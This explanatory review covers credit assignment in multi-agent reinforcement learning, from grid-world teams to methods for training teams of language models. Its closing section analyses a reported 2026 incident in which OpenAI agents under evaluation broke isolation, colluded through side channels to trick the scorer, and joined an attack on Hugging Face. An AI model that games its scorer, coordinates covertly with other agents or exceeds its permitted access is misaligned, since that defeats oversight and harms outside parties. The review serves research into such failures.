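The table gives the full results for the training run described earlier, in which the agents trained without shuffling and agent 3 nearly always took landmark 3. The first number in each cell is the percentage of successful episodes with its usual teammates in which the agent covered that landmark. The second is the percentage of episodes in which the whole team succeeded when two scripted partners occupied the other landmarks.

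| | Landmark 1 | Landmark 2 | Landmark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 74 / 65 | 25 / 42 | 1 / 3 |
| Agent 2 | 25 / 28 | 75 / 75 | 0 / 2 |
| Agent 3 | 1 / 5 | 0 / 2 | 99 / 78 |

The researchers know exactly how the partners in this test behave, which is not the case in cross-play. When landmark 3 was free, the team did better with these partners than with agent 3's usual teammates (78 percent compared with 48 percent) because these partners reliably do their part.

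The 78 percent also indicates that Agent 3 could reach a landmark in time and that unfamiliar partners did not confuse it in general, so neither problem explains the failures. Landmark 3 is not easier to reach than the others, because the landmarks appear in new positions in each episode. It is identified by its place in the agent's input, where two of the 14 numbers give its relative position. Agent 3 seems to have learned to steer toward whatever point those two numbers describe.

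The team still failed in at least 95 percent of episodes once a partner was visibly on landmark 3, when an agent pursuing full coverage could have moved to the free landmark. If agent 3 was pursuing full coverage but wrongly expected its partners to take landmarks 1 and 2, that would explain a wrong first move but not these later failures.

Agents 1 and 2 were less rigid. With its usual teammates, agent 1 took landmark 2 in a quarter of successful episodes. In the test, the team succeeded 42 percent of the time when landmark 2 was free and 3 percent of the time when landmark 3 was free. These agents had learned to vary their behavior about as much as their usual teammates required.

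Collision counts give indirect evidence of where agent 3 went in the failed episodes, which the success rates do not show. Across five training runs, Matiisen and colleagues found that the average collision count rose from 0.5 with the usual teammates to 6.3 with scripted partners. The increase is consistent with agents crowding onto occupied landmarks, although the scripted partners also contribute to it because they go straight to their landmarks.

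The five runs together support the same interpretation. An agent that always went to the same landmark would succeed in at most about a third of episodes, averaged over which landmark is free, and the unshuffled agents averaged 31 percent. The table compares this with the results of three changes to training.

| Training | With usual teammates | With scripted partners |
|---|---|---|
| Standard MADDPG | 55.2% | 31.0% |
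| Shuffled order of agents | 43.0% | 40.4% |
| One policy network for all agents | 32.8% | 38.0% |
| Several policies per agent | 60.8% | 29.5% |

Shuffling changes where each teammate's data appear in an agent's observation, so the agent can no longer rely on the first-listed teammate going to the same landmark each time. It nearly closed the gap in scores between familiar and scripted partners, partly because the agents scored higher with scripted partners and partly because they scored lower with their own teammates. Only the gain with scripted partners was statistically significant (p = 0.044, compared with p = 0.087 for the loss).

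The shuffled agents reached 40.4 percent, which was better than a rigid agent could do but far below the 78 percent that agent 3 reached when its favorite landmark was free. Training with several policies per agent was meant to provide more varied teammates, but it did not help with scripted partners because these policies also developed favorite landmarks.

The probing results come from shuffled agents, but the table of favorites comes from an unshuffled run, so we cannot conclude from them that agent 3 knew where its teammates were going and ignored that information. The unshuffled run shows a role that earned the team reward under the usual conditions.

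### Units that make an agent wait or proceed

*Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares cooperating mice with pairs of trained agents. Its agent experiments include the kind of intervention missing from the landmark study.

The two agents move on an 8-by-8 grid with a barrier down the middle. Each side has a "poke" square and a "water" square, named after the original task for mice, which poke their noses into a port to get water. If the agents enter their poke squares within two steps of each other, each receives 2 points, and 2 more when it reaches its water square. The penalty is 0.5 points for each missed attempt and 0.1 for each ordinary step. The squares move to new random places after every success, so a memorized route does not work. The agents earn points only by poking together, but each collects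 its own water, so their rewards may differ slightly from step to step.

Each agent has its own network of 256 recurrent units, whose activity carries over from one step to the next. Ten pairs of agents trained with independent PPO, first in a phase where each agent earned rewards alone and then in the cooperative phase. Each agent's input includes the positions of its partner and its partner's poke square.

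Partner information affected behavior. When Jiang and colleagues removed the partner's position from the input of trained agents, joint pokes fell substantially. The same change had no effect on agents from the individual phase. Agents trained without this information from the start learned to get water alone but never learned to cooperate.

The researchers then looked for units whose activity followed the two agents' distances from their poke squares:

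- "Hold" units were active when the agent was close to its square and the partner was still far from its own.
- "Proceed" units were active when both agents were approaching their squares.

Both kinds were more common after the cooperative phase than after the individual one. Extra training time could explain part of this increase, since the cooperative phase came second.

To test what these units do, the researchers set up to 40 of them to zero in each network. Removing either kind reduced joint pokes. Without hold units, the agents poked about as often but missed more, as one would expect if they no longer waited. Without proceed units, total pokes fell by 73 percent and misses did not increase. Removing random units had little effect, whether the researchers matched the number of units removed or the amount of activity lost.

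One group of units affects waiting and the other affects poking, a difference that general damage to the network would not explain. This is much stronger evidence than a successful probe alone. The agents' networks combine information about the partner and the agent itself, and the policy uses the result.

The units still encode quite specific information. A hold unit responds to a difference between two distances. Acting on that difference requires a rule such as "wait while the partner is far away", and in this task that rule always serves the team because a poke without the partner loses points. An agent that had learned only this rule would behave the same way as one that encoded the conditions for a joint reward.

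The agents could also cooperate with partners they had not trained with, but only after further training in which their partners changed between episodes. This fits the earlier finding that agents become more flexible when a rigid routine earns less reward.

### Shared activity in agents that compete

If each member of a pair carries information about the other, activity in the two networks may start to vary together. Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025) measured this in mice and in trained agents in *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*. Their main agents were opponents, so shared activity does not by itself show that two agents have become parts of one system with one objective.

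A "chaser" earned reward for colliding with an "explorer", which earned reward for visiting new squares. Both moved on a 10 by 10 grid, and each saw only the 7 by 7 area around it. Each agent was trained with PPO on its own reward, and the agents shared no weights.

To find the shared activity, the researchers recorded both networks over time. Let X and Y be the two recordings, with one row for each time step and one column for each unit. They split the covariance between the recordings into matched pairs of directions:

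XᵀY = W_X Δ W_Yᵀ

The first columns of W_X and W_Y describe the two activity patterns, one in each network, that vary together most strongly. The second columns describe the next strongest pair, and so on. The researchers counted a pair as shared only if its patterns were more strongly correlated than in recordings with shuffled timing. Together, the shared patterns define the *shared neural subspace*.

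Trained chasers and explorers had significantly more shared directions than agents trained only to explore, which had almost none even when they could see the whole arena. Common input therefore does not explain the result. The agents also did not simply take the same actions at the same time.

Zhang and colleagues then removed the ten strongest shared directions from the chaser's activity h before the network chose an action. If W contains these directions as columns, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the new activity is

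h′ = h − WWᵀh.

With its shared activity removed, the chaser collided with the explorer less often, kept it in view for less of the time and stayed farther away. Removing a similar amount of random activity did not significantly reduce chasing behavior compared with the original agents. So at least part of the chaser's shared activity matters for the chase.

The chaser's network also contained more information about the explorer than the explorer's network did about the chaser, and chasers with more of this information collided with their opponents more often. This makes sense because a chaser has to follow its opponent's movements closely, while an explorer can earn reward whenever it finds a new square.

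Zhang and colleagues also found shared directions in three other environments, which included collaborative goals. Two networks can therefore develop shared activity whether their agents cooperate or compete. Shared activity shows that the agents' behavior is linked, but it is weak evidence that they have a common objective.

### What an agent may know about the team's progress

An agent's value function is a natural place to look for information about the team's progress, but in many teams the trained agents do not have one. MAPPO agents, for example, act without the central critic, and their policy networks are not trained to predict the return. VDN and QMIX agents keep their individual utilities, but these need not match any reward.

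Jiang and colleagues' agents are more informative in this respect because each agent's value estimate and policy use the same 256 units. After cooperative training, the value estimate rose when the partner poked, while in the individual phase it stayed flat. The rise was large when the agent was one or two steps from its own poke square and disappeared when the agent was too far away to arrive in time.

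The estimate therefore reflects how close the pair is to a joint success, not just what the partner is doing. But training teaches the value branch to predict reward, so successful training should produce some such pattern. The agent also does not use this estimate when it acts. To find out whether the policy uses the activity that represents progress, an experiment would have to change that activity without changing the partner's apparent position.

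### Testing for the team objective

A probe learns from examples with different labels, so it cannot be trained to detect the team objective when that objective is the same in every episode, as in ordinary training. Researchers could train a team on several objectives, such as covering the landmarks in some episodes and gathering at one of them in others. But if the observations stated which objective applied, the probe might only find a copy of that input.

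Evidence therefore has to come mainly from situations in which the objective and the usual routine require different actions. An agent may fail in these situations through *goal misgeneralization*, in which it keeps the skills it learned in training but uses them to pursue something other than what the reward measured. Suppose a delivery robot trains in buildings where the mailroom is always at the end of the corridor, then enters one where the mailroom is halfway along. If it still steers around obstacles but delivers the mail to the end of the corridor, it has misgeneralized its goal, whereas driving into the walls would show that it had lost its skills.

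Agent 3 in the landmark task comes close to the first case. It could still reach a landmark after its partners changed, but the team failed when coverage required it to go to a different one. Matiisen and colleagues describe this as overfitting to training partners and do not use the term goal misgeneralization. Showing that agent 3 was pursuing its own goal would require evidence that it also went to landmark 3 in the failed episodes.

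Many such goals are compatible with a team reward. Provided its teammates always took the other two landmarks, agent 3 would have earned the same reward in training whether it learned to cover landmark 3, to cover whichever landmark was free, or to minimize the total distance in the reward formula. The test with scripted partners distinguishes the first goal from the other two, but it cannot distinguish those two from each other, because going to the free landmark is also the best way to reduce the total distance.

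A different test could do this by disabling both teammates far from the landmarks, so that the remaining agent is the nearest one to all three. If the landmarks form a triangle with sides of length 1, standing on one of them gives a total distance of 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 and a reward of −2 per step. Standing in the center gives a total distance of 3 × 0.577 ≈ 1.73 and a reward of about −1.73. An agent that had learned to cover a free landmark would go to one of the three, while an agent that had learned to maximize the team reward would go to the center.

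The test would need two controls. Training another copy of the network alone on this task would show whether it can learn to stop at the center at all. Comparing the team-reward agents with agents trained on individual rewards, such as a reward for standing on a landmark, would show whether the team reward makes a difference. The test would also need many training runs, since agents with the same reward and score may have learned different goals.

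A negative result would be weak evidence, because an agent may have learned a rough version of the objective, such as "landmarks should be covered", that fails in such an unusual situation. A positive result would be more informative. Training with two working teammates does not reward an agent for standing between the landmarks, so a routine learned in that training would not explain why it went there.

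## Training teams of language models on one reward

The agents in the earlier experiments began as untrained networks and had to learn everything from the team reward, including how to move. A language model begins team training with broad competence and can already follow an instruction such as "check this proof", so the training mostly adjusts existing abilities.

A language-model agent acts by writing a message. There are far too many possible messages for an algorithm to score them all, as COMA can with five moves on a grid, so it can only sample a few.

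The agents also usually take turns. If agent 1 writes a plan for a task x and agent 2 reads it before writing a solution, the probability of the joint action is

π(a₁, a₂ | x) = π₁(a₁ | x) × π₂(a₂ | x, a₁)

Agent 2 can therefore fit its action to agent 1's. The XOR game, in which the two agents have to choose different actions, becomes easy if agent 2 sees agent 1's choice. Turn-taking does not solve every coordination problem. In the penalty game, action b still looks best to agent 1 as long as agent 2 replies at random. But if agent 2 replies sensibly from the start, action a is worth 10 and action b only 2.

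In many teams, the agents share one set of weights but get different prompts, such as "you are the planner". If every agent also reads everything the others have written, the team is close to one model writing in several roles. It is less like a single model when each agent sees only its own subtask.

### One update with a shared reward

Liu, Chen and colleagues introduced multi-agent group relative policy optimization (MAGRPO) in 2025. *History Matters* (2026) reports that they used it to train several language models jointly on writing and coding tasks. *MAS-OPD* (2026), which includes MAGRPO as a baseline, describes separate agent policies that all learn from one team reward, with no role-specific rewards.

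MAGRPO builds on GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task and so does not need a critic. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, describe GRPO for a team in these steps:

1. The team makes N separate attempts at the same task.
2. A grader gives each finished attempt i one score, Rᵢ.
3. The algorithm computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the N scores. The advantage of attempt i is Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ)/σ.
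4. Every message in the attempt gets this advantage, whichever agent wrote it.
5. Each agent updates its policy on its own messages, using PPO's clipped objective.

MAGRPO assigns credit the same way, as Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Trace Is the State*. Suppose a planner and a programmer make four attempts at a coding task, and only the first program works. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

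| Attempt | Plan | Program | Score | Advantage for both agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | Works | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | Good | Has a bug | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | Poor | Fails | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Poor | Fails | 0 | −0.58 |

The good plan in attempt 2 gets a negative advantage because of the programmer's bug. Across the group, however, good plans have an average advantage of (1.73 − 0.58)/2 = +0.58 and poor plans have an average of −0.58, so the planner still learns to favor good plans. Like MAPPO, the method relies on averaging. If all four attempts had received the same score, the team would have learned nothing from this task.

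Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) calculate in *COSAC* that the variance of this shared signal grows in proportion to the number of agents. This matches the earlier calculation for agents that share a score.

The comparison with the group average also becomes less fair as a conversation goes on. After the planner writes four different plans, the programmer receives four different prompts, and *MAS-OPD* points out that ordinary GRPO does not account for this. A programmer that received a poor plan may get a negative advantage for good work.

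*Stronger-MAS* (2025) introduces a variant called AT-GRPO, which groups messages by agent and turn. Chen and colleagues explain that the method compares several messages that one agent wrote in the same context, scores each with an immediate check, and continues only from the best. Its agents therefore learn from more than the final result. Accuracy on planning tasks rose from a baseline of 14–47 percent to 96.0–99.5 percent, while gains on coding averaged only 3.87–7.62 percent. Whether shared or specialized policies worked better depended on the task.

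### When one agent stops contributing

A team of language models can develop a lazy agent even when its members take turns and can read each other's work. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found this in ReMA, a framework that splits mathematical reasoning between a meta-thinking agent, which plans and monitors the work, and a reasoning agent, which carries out the steps. Both agents use the same weights, and every turn gets the same credit, based on the final answer.

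The researchers measured how much a message mattered by blocking the model's attention to it and calculating the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions for the next message with and without the block. A value near zero means the message hardly affected those predictions.

Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell toward zero, while the meta-thinking agent's grew. The reasoning agent often sent blank messages, or only summarized or copied what the other agent had written. After 150 training steps, the team's reward also collapsed to zero.

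The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks for the 7-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions of the base model. Dr. MAMR is Zhang and colleagues' improved method.

| Method | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Two roles, prompting only | 50.24 | 55.41 |
| Two roles, trained with ReMA | 51.97 | 57.24 |
| One agent, trained with GRPO | 55.08 | 58.05 |
| Two roles, trained with Dr. MAMR | 58.43 | 62.49 |

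ReMA training improved the team on average, but a single trained agent did better.

Zhang and colleagues trace the laziness to ReMA's training objective, which divides each attempt's contribution to the update by its number of turns, rather than to the shared reward alone. If two attempts both succeed with an advantage of +1, one in two turns and the other in four, each turn gets a weight of 1/2 in the short attempt and 1/4 in the long one. Training therefore more strongly reinforces the choices that led to the short attempt. Early in training, attempts with a lazy agent had fewer turns than others.

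The paper also claims that short attempts get a smaller penalty when they fail, but its formula implies the opposite. With an advantage of −1, the short attempt gets a weight of −1/2 and the long one −1/4. The division favors short successes and long failures, so the formula alone does not show that it makes agents lazy overall. The experiments are better evidence that the division does harm. When Zhang and colleagues put it back into Dr. MAMR, accuracy fell on all four benchmarks they tested, including a drop from 62.5 to 55.0 percent on AMC23.

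Dr. MAMR makes two other changes:

- Messages earn a bonus for influencing the next message. The algorithm averages this influence over messages with a similar meaning from other attempts, so that the estimate depends less on one particular wording.
- The reasoning agent can discard its own earlier messages and start again. It earns a reward if this makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely.

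Even without the restart option, the team did better than ReMA on the same four benchmarks. So the ReMA team had not found the best joint policy possible with the kinds of messages it used.

Unlike a difference reward, the influence bonus isn't tied to the team's score, so a message that misleads the other agent can still earn it. With this bonus, the agents no longer learn from the team reward alone, although the team's accuracy rose in these experiments.

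### Unstable updates

Another problem arises when some agents write more messages than others. Suppose nine of ten attempts succeed, so μ = 0.9 and σ = 0.3. A search agent writes one message in each successful attempt and nine in the failed one. Nine of its messages get an advantage of +0.33 and nine get −3. The average squared advantage is 4.56, compared with 1 for an agent that writes one message per attempt.

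Feng and colleagues show that the size of agent k's updates depends on the factor

(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²) / σ²

where μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, counted once for each message agent k wrote. For the search agent, both are 0.5, and the factor is (0.25 + 0.16)/0.09 = 4.56. When this factor becomes large, the updates can suddenly grow and destabilize the whole team.

To remedy this, Dr. MAS replaces μ and σ with μₖ and σₖ. The search agent's advantages become +1 and −1, and the factor becomes 1. Compared with ordinary GRPO, the change raised average accuracy over 16 tries by 5.6 percent in mathematics and 15.2 percent in multi-turn search, and it removed most of the sudden jumps.

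The method makes updates more stable, but it doesn't identify which message helped, because the agents still learn from the same team reward and all of an agent's messages in one attempt get the same advantage.

### Removing a worker

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) trains a team in which a planner divides a question among workers. The planner and workers all use the same model. The method, SHARP, masks one worker's part of an attempt and credits that worker with the resulting drop in score. SHARP is named after the Shapley value, but it considers only removal from the full team, so its credit is in effect a difference reward. Each worker's total reward is a weighted sum of the team result, this credit, and a score for valid tool use. The planner's credit depends on the average of its workers' positive credits.

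With an 8-billion-parameter model, SHARP averaged 32.56 on four benchmarks, compared with 30.81 for the best multi-agent baseline, which used only the shared result, and 27.89 for a single agent trained with GRPO. On MuSiQue, where questions require several connected facts, accuracy rose from 47.00 to 47.60 with added credit for the planner alone, to 48.00 with added credit for the workers alone, and to 50.76 with both.

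After training, 12.96 percent of the workers had positive credit and 4.40 percent had negative credit. Removing any one of the remaining 83 percent would not have changed the result. Some of these may still have been useful, for example if two workers found the same fact.

Chen and colleagues add that deleting a message changes what later agents read. The comparison therefore measures the value of the agent's presence. Comparing the message with others the agent could have written is more useful for learning which message it should write.

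### Replaying the conversation

Chen and colleagues' method, C3, makes this comparison by running the alternatives. It returns to the point where an agent wrote a message, replaces the message, and lets the rest of the team finish the task. This is possible because a conversation can restart from any message if the record contains everything the agents read, whereas restoring an earlier state of a physical environment is difficult or impossible.

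In the C3 experiments, a "reasoner" writes a plan and an "actor" writes the solution. For each problem, C3 samples two plans and four solutions for each plan. Suppose three solutions succeed after plan A and one after plan B, so the plans have values of 0.75 and 0.25. C3 compares each alternative with the average of the others, which gives the plans advantages of +0.5 and −0.5. It compares each solution only with the other three for the same plan, so a correct solution under plan A gets an advantage of 1 − 2/3 = +0.33, and the wrong one gets 0 − 1 = −1. These eight attempts require ten messages because four solutions share each plan, while eight independent attempts would require 16.

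The researchers trained two-agent teams with five random seeds per method and limited messages to 512 tokens, or word fragments. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, C3 reached 82.8 percent, compared with 74.5 for MAGRPO and 69.3 for MAPPO. On the easier GSM8K, C3 and MAGRPO both reached 93.4 percent. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, C3 improved on the starting model by an average of 2.26 points across four benchmarks and MAPPO by 1.17, but this test used only one trained model per method.

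Chen and colleagues also tested how accurate the credit was. They ranked alternative messages using 16 new continuations of each and used this ranking as a reference. C3, with four continuations, had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the reference, compared with 0.29 for a critic trained on the same data.

The estimates were less reliable in longer chains. The researchers split the continuations of the first agent's messages into two halves and checked whether both halves ranked the messages in the same order. The correlation was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten, mainly because the first agent's choice of message made almost no difference to the final result in the ten-agent chain, so there was little difference to rank.

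C3 also requires the record to contain everything that affects the rest of the attempt. A web page that changes between two runs would break this condition. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, shows how much difference hidden information can make when researchers have only text logs and can't rerun anything. Suppose a hidden switch is on half the time, the agent acts exactly when the switch is on, and the reward is always 1. The log never shows what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently, so researchers can't tell from it whether the action helped or hurt.

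### Estimating credit without replays

C3 needs the final reward for every continuation, which is expensive if grading takes long. Deshmukh and colleagues designed COSAC to estimate counterfactual credit without additional grading. In its basic form, it assumes, like VDN, that the team reward is approximately a sum of the agents' contributions:

1. The algorithm records a batch of team attempts and their rewards.
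2. It sorts each agent's messages into categories, such as the answer the agent chose, and fits a contribution for each category.
3. For each agent in turn, it samples how later agents would respond to its actual message and to alternatives.
4. It scores these hypothetical conversations with the fitted contributions, and the difference is the agent's credit.

Suppose two agents answer a science question one after the other. A correct answer contributes 0.2 if it comes from agent 1 and 0.6 if it comes from agent 2. Agent 1 is right half the time. Agent 2 is right 80 percent of the time after a correct answer from agent 1, 30 percent of the time after a wrong one, and 55 percent of the time overall. When agent 1 answers correctly, its credit is

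0.2 × (1 − 0.5) + 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.55) = 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25.

COMA would give agent 1 only the first part, 0.10, because its baseline keeps the teammates' actions fixed. The second part is credit for helping agent 2.

The researchers trained teams of four 0.6-billion-parameter models on ten science questions. They varied the team reward between full consensus on the correct answer and the agents' individual correctness. The table shows the final team reward with its standard error.

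| What the team reward measures | MAGRPO | C3 | COSAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct consensus | 0.838 ± 0.043 | 0.650 ± 0.112 | 0.910 ± 0.039 |
| Equal mixture | 0.897 ± 0.047 | 0.806 ± 0.072 | 0.925 ± 0.028 |
| Individual correctness | 0.922 ± 0.027 | 0.625 ± 0.081 | 0.903 ± 0.038 |

COSAC's lead over MAGRPO was largest when success depended on agreement. When the reward was individual correctness, MAGRPO finished slightly higher, although COSAC's average reward during training was higher. With only ten questions, the evidence for either method is weak. Even the largest difference, 0.072, is only about 1.2 times its standard error if we treat the two sets of results as independent.

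In a second test, a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finalizer wrote short programs. Deshmukh and colleagues report that COSAC reduced training regret, the average shortfall from a perfect reward during training, by 61 percent compared with MAGRPO. One of the ten tasks accounted for 81 percent of that reduction, and without that task the reduction was 24 percent. In 22 of 30 paired runs, both methods ended with the same reward, so the benefit was mostly faster learning.

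In simulated choice problems where the researchers could calculate the correct credit, COSAC helped more in larger teams. MAGRPO learned slightly better with two agents, but COSAC had lower regret with ten (0.102 versus 0.125). COSAC's basic model, like VDN, misses interactions between agents. The researchers can add terms for pairs of agents, but the number of terms grows quickly with team size.

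Chen and colleagues found that C3 clearly beat MAGRPO, but in Deshmukh and colleagues' experiments it did worse than MAGRPO under every reward. For their simulated problems, Deshmukh and colleagues attribute this to the additional reward evaluations C3 needs, which left fewer policy updates within the same budget. Chen and colleagues used two agents and gave each method the same budget of eight attempts per problem, which let C3 reuse each plan. The value of more accurate credit therefore depends on how much of the budget it uses. Each group found its own method to be the best.

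### Kimi K2.5 and the trained orchestrator

These experiments used between two and ten agents, but commercial systems can be much larger. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines an *agent swarm* as a system in which an *orchestrator* divides a task, creates subagents while the system is running, and combines their results. The orchestrator gives each subagent a role, a model, tools and its own context. The subagents can work in parallel, and the team's size is not fixed in advance.

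Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is the best-documented industrial case in Zhang's (2026) survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*. Moonshot trained its swarm with Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning and reports that the swarm can use up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps. For the next version, K2.6, it reports 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. Zhang treats these company figures as a description of the deployed system rather than as independently verified facts about training.

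Zhang calls Kimi the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator and works through its reward, which combines several terms. In general, rewards for orchestration can measure how much time the system saves by working in parallel, how well it divides the task, and how well it combines the results. Such terms can conflict with the team objective. For example, an orchestrator that earns a bonus for working in parallel may start subagents that the task does not need.

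Other developers have disclosed less about training. OpenAI describes its Codex app as a way to manage software agents that work in parallel. Anthropic's Claude Code lets users define subagents, and Anthropic has described how 16 copies of Claude built a C compiler together. As of May 4, 2026, neither company had said whether it uses reinforcement learning to train coordination between agents, according to Zhang's survey. From the outside, a system trained as a team can look the same as one that coordinates only through prompts and software.

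### Training every agent or only the orchestrator

If every agent is trained on the team's outcome, all updates are meant to increase the same expected reward. Peshkin and colleagues' result also holds for agents that take turns, because the probability of a conversation is still a product of one factor per message. Apart from the distortions caused by clipping and normalization, such training is a single local search for a higher team reward. The search can still end at a joint policy in which one agent does almost nothing, as ReMA shows.

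The alternative is to train the orchestrator and keep the subagents fixed. The subagents then work like tools for the orchestrator, so training is again a single-agent problem. Because the subagents aren't learning, they no longer change the orchestrator's environment during training. The algorithm also doesn't have to divide credit among the agents, which is a considerable advantage in large teams, although it still has to find out which of the orchestrator's own decisions mattered.

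The disadvantage is that training searches only for the best way to use the subagents as they are. Suppose a subagent answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60 percent of the time. The orchestrator might learn to ask three subagents and take the majority answer, which raises accuracy to

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 64.8 percent

if their errors are independent. Further training might make a single subagent right 90 percent of the time, but training the orchestrator alone cannot find this improvement. Even a perfect orchestrator could therefore leave the team below the optimum it would reach if every agent could change.

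A system with a trained orchestrator may still adjust well when something goes wrong. If a subagent returns a useless report, the orchestrator can give the subtask to another one. The system then behaves somewhat like a single optimizer because one trained agent directs the others, but the subagents need not have learned anything about the team objective. If the team reward never changes their weights, anything they do for the overall task comes from their earlier training and the instructions they receive.

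The two approaches are harder to separate when the agents share weights. In ReMA and SHARP, an update based on the planner's messages also changes the model that the workers use. To train only the orchestrator, developers have to give the subagents a separate, frozen copy of the model.

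## Whether language models trained in groups act for the group

A language model that trains on a shared reward could learn to give up its own result when that helps the group. It might keep doing so later, when each agent is scored separately. In 2026, people debated whether this behavior, called *reward sacrifice*, could explain an incident in which many OpenAI agents under evaluation worked together without permission.

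The hypothesis is an inference from what the agents did to the training that might have produced it. Its proponents trained no models, compared no reward schemes and ran no held-out tests, so there are no effect sizes to report.

Suppose five agents each work on their own hard task, and each has a 20 percent chance of solving it. If each agent's reward is the number of tasks the group solves, the expected reward is 5 × 0.2 = 1. Suppose one agent then gives up its task and finds a method that raises the other four agents' chances to 40 percent. Every agent's expected reward, including the helping agent's, rises to 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, so training makes this choice more likely. If each agent were rewarded only for its own task, the same choice would lower the helping agent's expected reward from 0.2 to 0, and training would discourage it.

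Training with subagents would not by itself teach reward sacrifice, because a subagent that reports to an orchestrator and submits no answer of its own has no individual score to lose by helping. For an agent to learn reward sacrifice, helping also has to carry over to situations where it no longer increases the agent's reward, which would be goal misgeneralization.

### What is known about the training

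OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the hypothesis some support. OpenAI trains and deploys systems in which several agents communicate about the same task. During training, it found rare cases in which agents without tools for communicating collaborated through side channels. It believes this behavior began as a generalization from multi-agent training. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also names training as a possible contributor to the incident.

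However, agents can learn to collaborate when each is rewarded only for its own result, as long as the help they get is useful. OpenAI's remark therefore does not establish that the agents shared a reward. OpenAI has used team rewards for agents that played the video game Dota 2 and for others that played hide-and-seek, but those agents were not language models.

Training on individual rewards can make language models less cooperative. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) studied social dilemmas, in which agents that follow their own incentives can make everyone worse off. The models tended to cooperate at first, but standard reinforcement learning made them opportunistic. Recent models may also fail to cooperate without such training. In four social dilemmas described in Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation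 Infrastructure*, they mostly defected when no mechanism supported cooperation.

These results make it less likely that capable models help one another in every setting. But the OpenAI agents were not in a social dilemma of this kind, because one agent could pass its task without making another fail. So the results don't show that those agents must have trained on a shared reward.

Proponents of the hypothesis also cite an August 2026 Anthropic study in which the agents cooperated less smoothly. But the models and tasks differed as well as the training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the reward.

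### The July 2026 incident

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for the research organizations METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks, many of which were impossible to solve in the intended way. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

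About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the agents aimed to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it into giving them a passing score.

In their reasoning, agents called one another "peers" and the whole group a "collective". Many were excited to find the others. Some helped with tasks unrelated to their own, and some passed on their notes when their runs were about to end. Wijk and colleagues did not notice agents concentrating on their own tasks and leaving the general work to others.

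The investigators had AI agents classify why 100 participants joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have several motives.

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labor | 25 |
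| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping peers, empowering the collective, or reciprocity | 21 |

Most of this cooperation does not require concern for the group. An agent with an impossible task would benefit from a general way to trick the scorer, and so would its peers. The cases where agents risked their own scores to run experiments for the others are more surprising.

One agent with a large remaining budget hesitated to end its run for such an experiment. After others urged it on, it reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Like many volunteers, it believed that it had disqualified itself by seeing an answer obtained in a forbidden way. It was wrong, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how agents found their answers.

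The agents' beliefs about their own chances affect what we can infer from these sacrifices. Let p be an agent's estimate of its chance of passing, G the number of additional passes it expects its experiment to bring the others, and w the weight it gives to another agent's pass relative to its own. It should run the experiment if

wG > p.

Suppose G is 2. An agent with an 80 percent chance of passing would volunteer only if w were above 0.4, but one with a 1 percent chance would do so if w were above 0.005. Agents that volunteered when they expected to lose almost nothing may have given very little weight to the group. Recruiters also looked for agents with little budget left, which made small sacrifices more common than large ones.

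Another agent had proposed a way to send the group information about the scorer after submitting a task. When its own turn came, it removed the experiment because it decided the benefit was too small to justify the risk to its task, so it did not put the group first unconditionally.

All of this evidence depends on what the agents wrote in their reasoning, which may not show what caused their behavior. Wijk and colleagues also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. They found that it made errors and often adopted the perspective of the agents it was analyzing. They did not have time to check the motive classifications in detail, and they did not investigate how training had produced the behavior.

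### Rival explanations

An agent that values the group's result should help when it expects the group to gain, even if nobody asks. Some of the agents' behavior in the incident fits this description. Agents shared discoveries with no clear benefit to themselves, and one described leaving behind evidence that it would never see as "altruistic".

Agents may instead have followed instructions from whichever agent was coordinating them. If a developer trains subagents on the orchestrator's result, a subagent can earn reward by doing what it is told, without working out how its part contributes to that result. If it later finds a message board full of assignments, it may carry those out too, even when that lowers its own score.

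Wijk and colleagues say agents may have taken requests on the board as instructions, and one researcher told them that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work that originated with a single coordinator. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (2026) also reports that agents sometimes adopted goals from other agents. But following instructions does not explain why agents offered help before anyone asked for it.

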